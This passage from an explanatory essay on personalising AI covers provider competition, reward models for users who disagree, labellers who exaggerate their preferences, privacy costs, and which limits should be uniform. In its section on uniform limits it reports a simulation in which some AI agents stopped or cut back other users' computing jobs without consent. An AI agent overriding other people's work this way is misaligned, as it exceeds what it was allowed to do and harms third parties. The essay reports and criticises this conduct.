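| Nobody | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only grower 1, from provider 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Both growers | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With anonymous models, a provider that reveals the answer moves everyone from the first row to the last and loses 0.5, so withholding it is an equilibrium. With personalised models, provider 1 can tell grower 1 alone and gain 0.25. Provider 2 then does better by telling grower 2, so both growers learn the answer.

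The counterexample shows that anonymous models can lead to a bad equilibrium, but they don't always. If both providers reveal the answer, neither gains by being the only one to stop, because the growers would use the other. Collina and colleagues also give a stronger condition under which anonymous models are safe: each provider's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, with no negative weights, and a single rule, such as revealing everything, is best for all users. But adding one user can remove this protection if a provider would rather keep her uninformed. With personalised models, the original users keep their guarantee when she arrives.

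Whether real markets meet either condition is unclear. Collina and colleagues compared American demographic groups' survey answers with the predictions of several language models. Weighted combinations of models matched a group's answers better than any single model, and the match improved with more models. The stronger condition fitted less well, with errors 30 to 40 per cent larger. However, the models weren't competing for these groups, and the researchers measured average errors, while the theorems depend on the worst ones. The theory also assumes that users can find out which model serves them best, which is hard when it takes years to prove a medical answer wrong.

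Personalisation can be much worse for users when providers don't compete. Collina and colleagues cite earlier economic work in which a single sender with private channels tailors what it discloses to exploit each receiver. A lone provider could use a detailed profile of each user the same way.

### Learning from people who disagree

A company that wants to serve its users still has to learn what they want, and pooling everyone's feedback hides how they differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, a single reward model scores both replies about equally and satisfies neither user.

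In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead learn a reward model for each person from features that everyone shares. For chatbot replies, the features might be length, formality and caution, and people differ only in how much weight they put on each. Suppose a language model represents each reply with 4,000 numbers, and there are 1,000 users. Giving every user a separate weight on every number would take 4 million weights. If ten shared features are enough, defining them takes 40,000 weights and describing all the users takes another 10,000. Each new user adds only ten. The method works well only if users differ enough for their feedback to reveal every feature.

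A less resource-intensive option is to sort users into groups and train one model for each group. Park and colleagues' algorithm assigns each person to the group whose model best predicts her choices. With more groups, the models fit individuals better but each has less data to train on, so the best number of groups depends on how much feedback there is.

They tested both approaches on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. With the larger of two language models, the individual and grouped reward models both predicted choices significantly better than a shared one when training could also adjust the shared features. But the test used only five people, with 5,373 comparisons each, which is more feedback than almost any ordinary user would give.

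If the company can offer only one model, it has to combine the individual rewards. Park and colleagues use a family of rules that score each option by

(1/α) × log(average of exp(α*r*))

where *r* is each person's reward from the option. When α is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As α becomes more negative, the score depends more on whoever is worst off, and a large positive α favours whoever is best off. If reward is minus the squared loss, the office temperature depends on α as follows.

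| α | Setting | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 20.0° | 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| −0.1 | 20.4° | 2.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Towards −∞ (worst-off) | 21.0° | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Moving from 20 to 20.4 degrees cuts the minority's loss by a quarter and raises the average loss by only 5 per cent, so a small concession can be worthwhile. All these rules treat a unit of one person's reward as equal to a unit of another's.

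### Paying for influence

Combining reports gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose four people share the office. Three want 19 degrees, and one, Nadia, wants 23. If the system averages their stated targets, she can get exactly 23 by claiming to want 35. Park and colleagues give a similar example in which labellers state how strongly they favour each of two answers. Under the rule that protects the worst-off, a single labeller who overstates her view can make the combined result match her true view exactly, however many others disagree.

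Their remedy is to charge each person for the loss that her report causes the others. Without Nadia, the other three would set the room to 19 and lose nothing. Her honest report moves it to 20 and gives each of them a loss of 1, so she pays 3. Her own loss is 9, which brings her total to 12. If she claims to want 35, the room goes to 23 and her loss is 0, but she pays 48. If she says nothing, the room stays at 19 and her loss is 16. Telling the truth is her best choice, and Park and colleagues prove that it is best under this kind of scheme whatever the others report. Honest reports also produce the setting with the lowest total loss.

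The scheme works only if everyone trades money against discomfort at the same rate. Otherwise, a rich colleague who hardly notices the charge could still buy a warmer room by exaggerating. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as a tax, or that an AI company could build them into what it pays its labellers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider payments impractical in many real applications.

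In the office, the system could avoid payments by using the median target. Nadia can't move the median by exaggerating, because the other three all want 19. The room then stays at 19, and the average loss is 4 instead of 3. That increase is modest, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that guaranteeing honesty can reduce welfare much more in general. Without payments or further assumptions, any method that makes honesty optimal for all *k* labellers can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare. They also examined methods that don't guarantee honesty, and with one of these, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

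They propose estimating how much weight each labeller gives to a set of features, then using the median weight for each feature. If the system can adjust the features independently, this method is approximately manipulation-proof, and it approaches the best result as labellers and data increase. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that ordinary RLHF approaches a manipulation-proof rule when labellers always give the same answer to the same question. Labellers can then misreport which option they prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Nadia's false report worked only because she could overstate how far she was from the others.

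### What personalisation costs

Separate settings avoid the compromise but require enough data about each person. Suppose everyone in the first office moves to their own room, where a thermostat learns their target from comfort ratings. Each rating has a random error with a variance of 12, so it is typically off by about 3.5 degrees. A setting based on *n* ratings from that person alone has an average loss of 12/*n*, which is lower than the shared setting's loss of 3 only after more than four ratings.

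The thermostat can do better by combining the personal estimate with the group average of 20 degrees. After four ratings, a setting halfway between them has an average loss of 1.5, half that of either alone. The loss is 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority. People with unusual tastes still do worse because the group average is further from what they want, but they do much better than with a shared setting.

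A chatbot has to learn far more about a person than a single temperature. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests personalised reward models with 100 or 150 comparisons per user, and 50 for new users, to reflect how little feedback people give. *PerSPL* (2026) describes several designs that work with so little data by sharing most of the model between users, and proposes also learning from responses that a user has never compared. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that current reward models fall well short of the near-perfect accuracy possible on its test of individual preferences. One general model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly in 66 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the topic.

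Collecting more data about each person also reduces their privacy. A thermostat's record of comfort ratings reveals when someone is at home, and a chatbot's record may reveal her health or politics. Some people will give less feedback, or less honest feedback, if they know that the system keeps a profile, which makes the profile less accurate. Grouping users reduces the problem, because the system needs to remember only which group a person is in. With an anonymous model, the user can also state at the start what kind of help she wants. Collina and colleagues show that she has no reason to lie if the system gives her the best available treatment for the type of user she says she is. This takes one round of conversation and requires no stored profile, but it works only for preferences that people can describe.

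### Limits that should be the same for everyone

An agent that serves its own user perfectly can still harm others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares giving each user a separate AI agent with having a single agent serve everyone. In one simulation, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value even when they could message each other, while the single agent achieved 64 per cent.

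Many agents never acted, especially in large teams. Among those that did act, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Claude Opus 5 agents never did, although an Anthropic model judged consent and one author works at Anthropic. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a company that measured only average welfare might not notice the problem.

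Separate agents did much better with a few common rules. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. Using Claude Opus 5, separate agents succeeded for 71 per cent of urgent patients, compared with 84 per cent for a single agent. The researchers then told each separate agent to book urgent patients that day instead of offering them an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to complete the booking before ending the call. Their success rate rose to 95 per cent. This was a simulation with instructions tailored to one task, but it suggests that users can have their own agents while those agents share the same rules about other people.

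The best guide to which settings can vary between users is probably who bears the loss. If only the user does, her own preference is usually a good enough reason to change a setting, but if others bear any of it, her consent isn't enough.

| System | Can vary by user | Should not vary by user |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping software | Position within the lane | Minimum distance from cyclists |
| Insurer's drafting software | Order and layout of drafts | Fault risk above which a colleague must check a draft |
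| Coding agent | How often it asks about the user's own files | Protection of colleagues' files |
| Clinic's booking agent | Preferred doctor and time of day | Priority for urgent patients |

If the insurer's software were personalised to Omar's marks, it would stop drawing his attention to drafts with less than a 60 per cent chance of a fault. That would be convenient for him, but customers would bear the consequences of the faults he missed. Personalising a coding agent to a user who approves commands without reading them would create the same problem.

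Some limits should also be the same for every user because they protect users from the provider. If a company could vary how honestly it reports risks, or how easily people can stop the system, it would have the most to gain from doing so with the users least likely to notice.

A uniform limit has the same drawback as a single temperature, since it will be too strict for some people and too loose for others. A minimum distance from cyclists makes no difference to a patient driver but slows an impatient one on every journey. This is a reason to set few such limits and to define them by the harm they prevent, so that each user can choose how to stay within them.
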